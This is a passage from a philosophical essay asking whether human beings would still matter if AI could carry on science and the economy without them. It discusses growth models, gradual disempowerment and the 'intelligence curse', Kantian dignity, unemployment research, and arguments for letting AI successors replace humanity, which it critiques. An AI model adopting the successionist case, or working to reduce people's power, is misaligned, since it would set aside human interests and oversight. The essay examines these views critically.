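where G measures the amount of scientific work and β, which is positive, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In older models of this kind only people can do science, so in the long run technology grows only if the population does. If machines can do all the scientific bottlenecks, compute can grow instead. With compute growing at a rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g + g/β. If g is 20 per cent a year and β is 2, technology grows by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent.

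This growth is fast but not explosive. Output's growth rate would keep rising only if compute's did, and Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues encourage economists to model how the economy produces compute, which matters here because better science might speed up chip making.

The equations still give growth if the number of people is zero, but this doesn't prove that intelligence could continue without us, because the premises already assume that machines can do all the work. As Thompson and colleagues note, the formula for output also includes what consumers want. Without people, there would be no human consumers, and "feeding and sheltering people", one of Restrepo's bottlenecks, would disappear.

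### Will compute keep growing?

Labour's share of output falls towards zero only because compute keeps growing, so the share would level off if compute did. Thompson and colleagues give reasons to think growth could slow. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits.

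Better algorithms can make up for slower chips. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with 45-fold for more efficient hardware. But algorithms have theoretical limits, and automation can cost more than employing people even when the technology exists. One study they cite looked at computer vision tasks that machines can already do and found that employing people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

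Nothing physical can grow without bound, but this matters less than it seems because Restrepo's results only require compute to become large enough. Thompson and colleagues raise a more serious problem. If growth also needs rare earth minerals, doubling labour and compute won't double output.

Restrepo's assumption about pay is also optimistic, since AI companies may have few competitors. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models owners who can charge a higher markup as automation increases. Their income from markups rises from about an eighth of output to a quarter, and approaches half if AI also accounts for a growing share of production. The simulation doesn't include competition between AI firms and ordinary ones, so these figures are only a rough guide.

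### Jobs that only a human being can have

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace athletes. People watch sport partly because the players are human and find it hard. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, for example, but people still compete for the world championship.

Such jobs needn't hold back growth. Thompson and colleagues propose a weaker definition of AGI, which requires only that machines can do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit. Human athletes could then keep their jobs while the rest of the economy grew. Their earnings would depend on how people spend their money as they get richer. If people spent a steady share of their income on things they wanted humans to provide, such as live music or teaching, labour's share of income wouldn't fall to zero.

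Some roles require a human being by definition. A machine might bring up a child well or collect a thousand accounts of childbirth, but it would not be a human parent or a first-hand witness to human experience. Voting as a citizen also requires a human being as long as "citizen" means a human member of a political community, though a legislature could give machines the vote.

Humans would be logically necessary for intelligence to continue only if it couldn't continue without somebody filling these roles. A society of machines could repair its power stations and prove theorems without any human parents. It would need some way to settle disagreements about what to do next, but that wouldn't have to be a human electorate.

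Testimony is the most plausible exception, because it is a source of knowledge. If people died out, nobody could give new first-hand evidence of what grief or hunger is like for a human being, and machines would have only the existing records. Similarly, after the last survivor of Napoleon's march on Moscow died, historians could no longer interview anyone who had been there, but they kept finding mistakes in each other's accounts.

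### What people can bargain with

Workers have far more power when they are indispensable than when they are only useful. When only people could do repairs in the invented economy, a strike by all of them would have cut output from 1,000 to zero. Once machines can do repairs, the same strike would cut it only from 2,600 to 2,500. Restrepo ends his paper by writing that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

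*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people in large part because they depend on them. Governments have needed workers to tax and soldiers to fight, which gave them reasons to fund schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to shoot. Markets cater to consumers because consumers have money, which they mostly earn by working. If AI systems did the work and the guarding, people might still be able to vote, but rulers would lose less by ignoring them.

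Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps on payments from the state, but have less and less say in the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food or housing because machines outbid them for land and energy. Payments from the state wouldn't restore people's power, and might weaken it further, because people would rely on the government for money while it no longer needed their taxes.

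Some writers call this the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" that affects many countries with oil or minerals. A government funded by oil can neglect its people and still pay its army. But such governments differ widely in how they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, uses the same analogy but claims that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

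Eibl and Hertog think rulers in countries like Oman shared oil money partly because they feared a revolt. AI could weaken that motive by helping governments stop revolts. Norway is a more hopeful case. It puts its oil money into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. Democracies also pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, although the money comes largely from people who do work.

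*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems don't earn wages, all the income goes to their human owners, and if they do, governments can tax them. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power, not that humanity as a whole loses it. As long as AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see why heads of government and the bosses of AI companies would let themselves lose control. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but most people still might. It also relies on property rights, which give owners little protection if whoever controls the security forces stops enforcing them.

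Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe with little resistance. In his view, they include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down. People form movements and change their minds about technologies, and may do so before a technology arrives because they expect it. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from these reactions as well as from the AI itself.

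He is probably right that people would resist, but whether they succeed depends partly on when they start. A strike or a tax revolt works by withholding something the other side needs. In 2026, the people who repair the power grid could still eventually shut down the data centres by refusing to work. The proposal to tax AI use follows the same reasoning, since the aim is to pass laws while governments still have an incentive to do so.

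## Does a person's worth depend on being needed?

People who lose their bargaining power may well get worse treatment, but that is a prediction about how others will behave. It doesn't show that the treatment would be right. Many people still feel that if the world could do without them, they would be worthless, and they seem to reason like this:

1. Intelligence can continue without human beings.
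2. So human beings don't matter.

A premise is missing. Write N for "intelligence needs human beings" and M for "human beings matter". The first line is not-N and the second is not-M. To get from one to the other we need

M → N

which means that human beings matter only if intelligence needs them.

The premise that people matter only if they are needed is hard to believe. A hospital with six surgeons can lose any one of them and go on operating, but nobody thinks this makes the surgeons worthless. Someone who finds the argument convincing probably believes a weaker premise, that people matter only for what they do for intelligence, and expects them to do less and less. In the invented economy of calculation and repair, people were still useful after machines had learned both jobs, so on this view they would still matter a little. But if people matter for some other reason, they can matter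 without being needed, and both premises are false.

Both premises assume that intelligence is worth continuing. One reason to think so is that knowledge benefits someone, as a cure for malaria benefits people who have the disease. But then those people must matter apart from what they contribute to knowledge, or the explanation is circular. The other reason is that knowledge is good in itself, even if it never benefits anyone. In that case, some things matter without being useful, and it would be odd if this were true of theorems but not of people.

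### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant distinguished between price and dignity in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and it has dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. In a passage that McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant says that things that serve general human needs have a market price, while things that only please someone's taste have a "fancy price". He goes on to say that skill and diligence at work have a market price, wit and a lively imagination have a fancy price, and keeping promises on principle has inner worth.

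So Kant had already classed skill and diligence, which machines are now taking over, as things that have a price. In his terms, the automatic lamp was equivalent to the lighthouse keeper's work but not to the keeper.

One objection is that governments regularly put prices on people. British transport officials, for instance, value preventing one road death at roughly £2 million when they decide whether to build a safer junction. A Kantian can reply that this figure applies to small reductions in everybody's risk, including that of the people who pay for the junction, and doesn't allow anyone to kill a particular driver for a larger sum.

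Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is a status rather than a kind of value. People with this status are the ones who count as "everyone" when we ask whether a principle is universalisable, which for Kant means roughly that everyone could act on it. If Bader is right, dignity doesn't come in amounts, so it makes little sense to ask how much a person is worth compared with a machine that does better science.

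### Korsgaard's two distinctions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", among other phrases. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that these two phrases mean different things and that philosophers had got into trouble by conflating them. Her first distinction is about where a thing's value comes from, which is the thing itself if the value is intrinsic and some other source if it is extrinsic. Her second is about how we value the thing, either as an end, for its own sake, or as an instrument, for what it brings about.

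The distinctions can combine in four ways:

| | Valued for its own sake | Valued as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Value in itself** | A friend | The same friend, when she drives you to the airport |
| **Value from another source** | The pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation | Penicillin |

It is fine to value your friend as a driver if you also value her for her own sake. The pen is more controversial. It is valuable because Lincoln used it, and some philosophers think people now value it as an end. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), defend the general claim that a thing can have value as an end without having intrinsic value. Their own example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that the pen, the dress and the mink coat in Korsgaard's example cannot have value of this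 kind.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, suggests why such examples are hard to classify. A man who treasures his wedding ring values it for the sake of his marriage, not for its own sake and not, or not only, for its effects. Langton also points out that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anybody knew about it, so being useful is a way of *having* value as well as a way of being valued.

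The missing premise is that people's worth, like penicillin's, comes from their usefulness. One can reject this without claiming that people's worth comes entirely from within, since it might come from something other than usefulness, such as a relationship.

### Alone in the universe

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore suggested testing whether something has intrinsic value by imagining that it exists entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. A bus ticket fails this test because it is good only for riding a bus, and there would be no bus to ride.

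In a universe that contained only one woman and whatever she needed to stay alive, she would have no research to contribute to and nobody to help. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for her to be in agony thinks that something about her matters even though nobody needs her. Someone who thinks people matter only for what they do for intelligence has to say that her agony wouldn't matter. Few people would be comfortable with that answer, but this doesn't prove it wrong, because the thought experiment only shows what each of us already believes.

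Langton mentions a flaw in the test of imagining a thing existing alone. Rarity passes, because a thing that exists alone is rare, yet whether a thing is rare depends on what else exists. This matters for how people feel about AI. For thousands of years, nothing else on Earth could prove a theorem, and some of us may have thought that this made us special. Machines can take that rarity away. But a couple's first child doesn't lose worth when they have a second, so it would be strange if human worth depended on having no rivals.

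### People whom nobody needs

Real cases are better evidence than imaginary universes. Infants contribute nothing to knowledge, and most retired people have stopped contributing. A defender of the missing premise can reply that infants will be useful later. They can also reply that retired people were useful earlier, and that looking after them encourages younger people to work. Neither reply covers someone who has never contributed and never will.

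The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written for decades about her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Sesha can't speak and needs help with almost everything. She also loves music and is very affectionate. If people mattered only for what they do for intelligence, Sesha wouldn't matter, and hurting her would be wrong only because it would upset her family. Almost everyone finds that conclusion appalling.

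Governments have acted on something like the missing premise, though. Under Nazi Germany's T4 programme, officials sent psychiatric institutions forms asking what work each patient could do, and used the answers to help choose whom to kill. Staff murdered about 70,000 people in the programme's gas chambers in 1940 and 1941.

Kittay says Sesha matters because she is "some mother's child". Nobody survives infancy unless someone looks after them, and whoever does so treats the child as worth the trouble. In Korsgaard's terms, this makes Sesha's worth extrinsic, because it comes from a relationship, but she still has worth as an end. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that moral status depends on an individual's own capacities, objects that a mother's love gives reasons to the mother but not to strangers. Kittay answers that strangers can recognise the relationship because they were all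 somebody's children too. This seems to explain why strangers should support Sesha's parents better than it explains why an abandoned child matters as much as a loved one. Kittay and McMahan disagree about what gives a person a claim on us, but neither thinks it is usefulness.

### Could machines have dignity?

Kant's own account has difficulty with Sesha. McManus explains that for Kant people have dignity because they can choose their own ends, which Kant thought animals couldn't do. *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (an older English title for Kant's *Groundwork*) says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to the *conception* of laws. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without any idea of it, while somebody who repays a loan because she thinks people should repay their debts acts on a principle. Sesha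 may not be able to act on principles, and perhaps a machine could.

Today's language models can cite a principle as their reason for refusing a request. A Kantian would ask whether the model refuses *because* of the principle or only because its training made that output likely. The influence of training doesn't settle the question, since one could ask something similar about a child raised to be honest. But Kant wanted more than good behaviour with reasons attached. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he dismissed one account of freedom because it would make us no freer than a turnspit, a device that keeps a roast turning once wound up. There is no agreed test for the freedom he thought the turnspit lacked.

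Even if some machines did have dignity, human beings wouldn't have less of it. The price of a technician's labour falls when robots can do her job, because robots can substitute for that labour, but nothing can substitute for something with dignity. Eight billion people already have dignity without reducing each other's share. Living with such machines could still be very difficult. If one of them made a million copies of itself, would each copy get a vote and a claim to electricity? That would be a question about fairness between beings that matter, so it doesn't support the idea that people don't matter.

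A Kantian can try to include Sesha by saying that her worth depends on the kind of being she is. Korsgaard has defended a secular view of this sort, and the Catholic Church holds a religious one.

### Religious accounts

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by two of its departments, says that AI researchers call a system intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it produces them. The note says human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body and relationships with others, and that the capacity for understanding is part of human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". On this view, Sesha has that capacity as much as any professor does. The note also says that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and doesn't depend on skills or success, so it remains when someone is unconscious or too ill to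 do anything.

It isn't clear why belonging to a kind should matter so much. If a drug made most dogs as intelligent as people, a dog that missed its dose would belong to a mostly rational species, but we wouldn't obviously owe it what we owe a person. The Church can answer that God gave human nature to each human, so it doesn't depend on what most humans are like. This answers the objection only for readers who accept the theology.

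The note also says that God has called people to a unique role, which is to cultivate and care for the world. On this account, God gives people the role because of what they already are, so they don't earn their worth by performing it and wouldn't lose that worth if machines did it better. Some duties can't be carried out by anyone else, such as apologising to someone you have hurt. If caring for the world is a duty of that kind, people would still have it even if a machine kept every forest healthy.

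*Antiqua et Nova* claims that AI can't think and that, among other differences from humans, it has no body. Robots make that last difference less clear. But the argument about worth doesn't need either claim, because a thinking machine wouldn't stop Sesha from being made in the image of God.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote about the rights of industrial workers. Catholic Stand's opinion piece, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, reports that the encyclical criticises an "anti-human vision" that equates a full life with having more. But the piece calls the chapter on work disappointing because it relies on the ideas of 1891 and 1981.

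The objection seems fair against Leo XIII's 1891 argument that capital can't do without labour, which complete automation would make false. John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* (1981) is stronger. It says that work exists for people and not people for work, so work gets its dignity from the person who does it. That would still be true of somebody whose employer no longer needed her, though she would still need an income.

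### Excellence

Philosophers called perfectionists think that a good life means developing and using human abilities. Aristotle, for instance, thought that living well meant exercising reason well. If knowledge and achievement are a large part of a good life, machines that make every discovery first could make human lives worse.

The worry that people will no longer be needed is a serious one about how well their lives would go, which is different from how much they matter. When a violinist loses the use of her hands, we are sorry because something bad has happened to someone who matters. If she had lost her worth along with her playing, we would have much less reason to be sorry for her. Some writers, including Nietzsche on one reading, seem to rank people by their greatness. On that view, machines might lower our rank, but most of us would already be near the bottom.

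It is also unclear how much excellence machines would take away. Climbing a mountain is an achievement even if a cable car goes to the top. Medical research is different, because someone who finds a cure the day after a machine did has shown great skill but won't save any lives by it, and saving lives was part of what made the work worth doing.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd, writing in Prospect, says that we value human learning apart from its results. It teaches us to cope with frustration, assess evidence and question our prejudices, and she fears that AI will weaken our capacity to learn by offering shortcuts. She also claims that AI doesn't really explain anything, but her argument doesn't depend on this. Even if a machine knew everything, you wouldn't become more patient by asking it. But many people put up with the frustrations of learning because they need the result, and they might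 not bother if they could get it without the effort.

### Welfare

Utilitarians think we should bring about as much welfare as possible. They reject the idea that a person's worth depends on being needed, since a toothache hurts just as much if the person who has it never works again. But their view raises a different problem for human worth. Critics such as Tom Regan say it treats people like cups, valuing only the welfare they contain. Holding welfare then starts to look like another job that a machine might do better.

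Suppose each unit of electricity produces 10 units of welfare if a person gets it and 30 if some future machine does. Total welfare is highest if the machine gets all of it, even if the person freezes. Robert Nozick made a similar objection in 1974 with an imaginary "utility monster" that gets more out of everything than we do. We don't know whether any machine has welfare, let alone how to measure it, so nobody can apply this reasoning today.

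*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post responding to Korsgaard, offers utilitarians a partial defence. It distinguishes things for whose sake we have reasons to act from things that merely add value to something larger. A utilitarian can say that we should relieve Ann's pain for Ann's sake, and that the total only keeps track of what matters for each individual. This makes Ann much more than a container for value. But the total is unchanged, so the machine still gets the electricity. On this view, people would matter as much as ever but might still lose every contest for resources.

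### Feeling needed

In January 1793, Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian woman who had studied Kant's work, wrote to him that she felt "superfluous, unnecessary". She had given up the sciences and the arts because she didn't think she had enough genius to extend them and saw no need to know them for herself.

Langton uses the letter to criticise Korsgaard's later view that human beings confer value even on themselves. When Maria wrote the letter, she valued nothing, herself included. If people's value comes from their valuing themselves, she had none, and she was right to think that she didn't matter. Langton finds this unacceptable and thinks Kant would have too, because he held that a person's dignity doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about it. Langton seems right about this, and the same applies to someone who feels worthless because a machine has taken her job.

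But believing in dignity isn't much comfort. Maria had told Kant in an earlier letter that reading his moral philosophy didn't help her at all. He didn't reply to her second letter, and she took her own life in 1803. Feeling unnecessary can do a person terrible harm, even if they are wrong about their worth.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks how far that feeling might spread. In what he calls *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work but people still have plenty to do, such as exercising, shopping and bringing up children. In *deep redundancy*, these activities lose their practical point too. A drug would keep you fitter than running does, and a robot would calm your baby better than you could. Bostrom thinks that people could still have pleasure, absorbing activities and purposes they set for themselves. Traditions and relationships would provide other purposes. For example,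 it may matter to your friend that you, and not a machine, remembered her birthday.

John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), welcomes the end of paid work. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, because it could cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. He prefers a future built largely around games. Bernard Suits, a philosopher of sport, defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A good player can therefore excel at something that nobody needed done, and a team needs its goalkeeper only because everyone has agreed to play.

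A person can be needed to fill a role or as a particular individual. A power company depends *generically* on technicians, as a queue does on people, because any competent technician will do. A girl who wants her father to read to her wants him in particular, even if a machine reads better. Machines could take over every generic role without removing this second kind of need, but it would last only as long as people wanted each other's company.

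The best evidence about how it feels to be unnecessary comes from studies of unemployment. In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 237 studies that compared people with and without jobs. Unemployed people were about half a standard deviation more distressed, and 34 per cent had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people in work. Part of the gap could arise because distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs. But Paul and Moser also looked at 87 studies that followed the same people over time, in which distress rose by roughly 0.2 standard deviations when people lost a job and fell when they found one.

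Unemployed people lose income as well as work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the two effects in a 2022 experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some refugees paid work, gave others the same amount of money without work, and gave a control group neither. Work improved psychological well-being by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the control group, and money alone did much less. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. The researchers had created the job for the experiment, so even invented work can help. The work lasted only about two months, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

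People who lose their jobs may miss something other than being needed. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought that a job also gives people a timetable, company and a status. A study of British households by Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that people who moved from unemployment into work had better mental health with as little as eight hours a week, and that longer hours brought no further benefit. If these people mainly wanted to contribute, we might expect longer hours to have helped them more.

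Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in German survey data that long-term unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. Nobody needed their work any more than before, and their days can't have changed much. The researchers think satisfaction rose because retired people, unlike unemployed people, aren't failing to do what others expect of them. If they are right, people might suffer much less in a world where nobody expected them to work.

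The best-known study of a place where almost everybody lost work is less encouraging. Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed in the Depression. The villagers had far more free time, but borrowing from the library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though it had stopped charging. They were living on a fraction of their old wages, so the study can't show what people with enough money would do with the time.

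## Would the disappearance of humanity be a loss if intelligence continued?

If every person has dignity, it is wrong to kill or mistreat anyone, but it doesn't follow that there must always be people. A couple who decide not to have children do not wrong anyone. If every couple made the same decision, our species would die out in about 120 years, and this could happen without anyone hurting anyone else.

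So whether the end of humanity would be bad may depend on how it happens. Suppose that machines carry on doing science and repairing power stations after each of these:

- *Killing.* Somebody, or some machine, kills every human being.
- *Childlessness.* Everybody freely chooses not to have children, and the last people die of old age.
- *Merging.* People replace parts of their bodies and brains with machinery, or bring up artificial children instead of biological ones, until after some centuries no biological human beings are left.

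The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), calls the permanent end of our species *terminal extinction*. If we also leave no successors, Torres calls it *final extinction*. In the three cases above, the extinction is terminal but not final. One argument that this would be no loss is very short:

1. Intelligence is all that matters.
2. Intelligence continues.
3. So the world loses nothing that matters.

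The conclusion follows from the premises, and the three cases assume that the second premise is true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first. The killing case makes the first premise easy to reject. If intelligence were all that mattered, murdering eight billion people would be no loss as long as machines soon replaced their intelligence, and hardly anyone believes that. A defender can weaken the premise to say that individuals matter while they are alive but the species matters only for its intelligence. She can then condemn the killing and still see nothing to regret in childlessness or merging.

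### Whom would extinction wrong?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he guessed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because killing the last 1 per cent would also destroy humanity's future. If 100 million people would have been born every year for another million years, 100 trillion people would never live.

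The happiness of future lives is a powerful reason to avoid final extinction, but it doesn't favour human beings in particular. If machines had equally happy lives in equal numbers, the total happiness would be the same.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that preventing trillions of future people from existing doesn't make extinction wrong. She is a contractualist, which means roughly that she thinks an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist can't reject anything. In her view, the loss of civilisation doesn't count by itself either, because it isn't a complaint that any individual could make. She thinks extinction can be wrong only because of the pain and early death of existing people, or the psychological harm to them. Both are present if someone kills everybody. If everyone chose not to have children, there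 might be neither, provided that the choice was unanimous and that machines looked after the last generation once they were all too old to produce their own food.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that merely possible people have no claims on us. They draw on Parfit's late suggestion that coming into existence can be *good* for someone even though it isn't *better* for them than never existing. But if that gives possible people a claim to be brought into existence, possible machines with good lives would seem to have one too.

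Kaczmarek and Beard also argue, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our forebears. Many of them gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, and ending posterity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. But the sacrifices have already done a great deal of good. A soldier who died in 1944, for example, helped several generations. It is also unclear how far the dead can bind the living, since a farmer's daughter doesn't have to keep the farm just because her father worked himself to death for it.

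These objections and two others apply unevenly to the three cases:

| Objection | Killing | Childlessness | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die early | Yes | No, if machines look after the last generation | No, if the procedures preserve the person |
| People don't get to choose | Yes | Only if someone pressures them | Possibly, if those who refuse can't earn a living |
| Forebears' sacrifices become less worthwhile | Yes | Yes | Less clearly, since descendants of a sort still benefit |
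| Fewer good lives | Depends on the successors | Depends on the successors | Depends on the successors |
| Something irreplaceable ends | Yes | Yes | Depends on what "humanity" means |

### The case for successors

Some people think it would be good for AI to replace humanity, and they have begun to organise. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. When former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that AI should remain a tool, organiser Dan Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

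Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an earlier and gentler version in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as the children of our minds, which would inherit our culture as biological children inherit genes. He expected us to eventually fade away like aged parents, but thought little would be lost because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

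Moravec also argued that a person could become a machine. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of your brain while you are awake and writes a program that behaves the same way. You can switch back and forth between the layer and the program. Once you are satisfied that you can't tell them apart, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end, your skull is empty and the program is running on a computer. Moravec thought you would have survived, because your identity lies in a pattern, not in the matter that carries it.

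If he is right, merging needn't end anybody's life. But suppose the surgeon could make the whole program without removing anything. There would then be two of you, and you probably wouldn't agree to be killed just because the program worked. That suggests having the same pattern isn't enough for survival, although a gradual transition might make a difference. In any case, the argument doesn't apply to childlessness, where nobody becomes a machine.

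Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons. No single body governs humanity or can settle how the world should be run. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at human-level intelligence. Over time, the most intelligent things will tend to gain resources and power.

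The last step is doubtful, since the cleverest people don't usually run countries, though the gap in intelligence between people and future machines could be much larger than the gaps among people. More importantly, none of the four reasons shows that succession would be good. Sutton said that people could choose whether to feel proud of AI systems as their offspring or horrified by them, and that it was important for change to be voluntary. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as saying that we don't treat our children as "machines that must be controlled". That is true, but parents have good evidence that their children can feel, and children can usually flourish without the rest of their family dying.

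### Shiller's argument

The most careful case for succession is by Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It runs roughly like this:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that work against our own interests.
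3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and they would produce more well-being if they supported such creatures than if they supported people.
5. So, once we can create creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, we should bring about our own extinction.

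Shiller doesn't try to prove the first premise. He suggests that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, we should be able to build creatures that act as we do, and that we would then be under considerable pressure to think they had experiences too.

Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a more familiar principle, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more than we gain. Most people accept this about climate change. But our policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from a hot planet in 200 years wouldn't have existed if we had cut emissions. If their lives are still worth living, our pollution hasn't made any of them worse off. The principle must therefore be about how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. And if it is wrong to choose the lower level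 of well-being for our own benefit, he can't see why we would have no reason to choose the higher one.

Under his proposal, humanity would end through childlessness, perhaps with each generation much smaller than the one before. Nobody would be killed or forced to do anything. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do this, and calls it only "the good and decent thing" for our species to do. He accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to doubt its assumptions.

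Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections make life better, since a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. He replies that we could give our successors whatever obstacles would be best for them, and that we don't think ourselves lucky to be prone to cancer. He tells those who would rather improve human beings that starting from scratch is likely to be easier, and that even perfected people would need a lot of food and space.

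Shiller's reply about diversity weakens his own conclusion. He allows that we might keep a token number of people in small communities. A population of 100,000 would need about one eighty-thousandth of the resources of eight billion. If the reason for dying out is to free up resources, shrinking to that size would already free almost all of them. Shiller's premises may support a much smaller human population, but they give very little reason to make it zero.

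### Nobody there to benefit

Shiller's first premise includes consciousness, and most people who accept successors attach a similar condition. Nick Bostrom illustrated why in *Superintelligence* (2014) by imagining "a Disneyland without children", a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today. It works economic miracles, but it contains no conscious beings and nobody whose welfare matters.

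Bostrom described how competition could lead to intelligence without feeling. If firms can buy separate programs for planning, calculating and negotiating, a complete mind that also enjoys music may cost more than it earns. Such minds would gradually lose out to collections of programs that feel nothing, without anyone having chosen this outcome.

Comparing two imaginary societies can test the claim that intelligence is all that matters. Both prove the same theorems, correct the same mistakes and repair the same power stations, but the mathematicians in the first enjoy their work, while nobody in the second has any conscious experience. Intelligence continues equally well in both, so if the first is better, something other than intelligence matters.

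One might reply that the example is impossible, because any system that does all the same thinking would have to be conscious. If so, intelligence of the right kind would guarantee consciousness, but the example would still suggest that consciousness is at least part of what makes such intelligence valuable. Someone who thinks a theorem is worth having even if nobody enjoys it can also value joy.

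*Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, makes a different objection to treating one impressive-sounding quantity as the source of all value. By one standard mathematical measure, complexity is greatest when everything is random, and entropy is greatest in a dispersed cloud of gas. The essay claims that "intelligence" seems a safer choice only because nobody has a formula for it. This is a fair warning against maximising a formula, but it doesn't show that intelligence has no value, since happiness has no good formula either.

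The condition should be that successors have lives worth living *for them*, not just that they are conscious. A million machines in constant pain would be conscious, but it would be better if they didn't exist. Shiller assumes that his creatures have lives worth living, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether a real machine does. He calls the view that we could never know "a very reasonable stance", but says it doesn't affect the moral question because we might find out more later.

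### Keeping what we have

If our successors were conscious and happier than we are, would anything still be lost? Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes people who want to prevent extinction because it would rule out so many flourishing lives from people who think humanity itself is valuable and should be conserved.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that we should sustain things with such value. This gives us a reason to object if everyone chooses not to have children, even if everyone is happy with the decision. It doesn't require us to have as many children as possible, just as loving music doesn't require composing as much of it as possible.

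G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, defended a more general preference for existing valuable things in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He thought that people who care only about the amount of value in the world overlook the particular things that have it. Imagine a museum that could melt down a good bronze statue and cast a slightly better one. Cohen would keep the old statue. In symbols, he would replace it only if

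V(new) > V(old) + b

where b is an extra weight that the old statue gets because it already exists. Someone who just wanted as much value as possible would set b at zero.

*Alignment and succession* gives a similar example. A visitor offers to replace a forest's trees with plastic ones that are greener, smell better and attract more birds, and calls anyone who objects backward. One reader replied in the essay's comments that plastic trees are an unfair example. The reader said our forests are already poor, since loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader would be delighted by a forest of redwood-sized trees that grew peaches, but wouldn't replace every existing forest with it.

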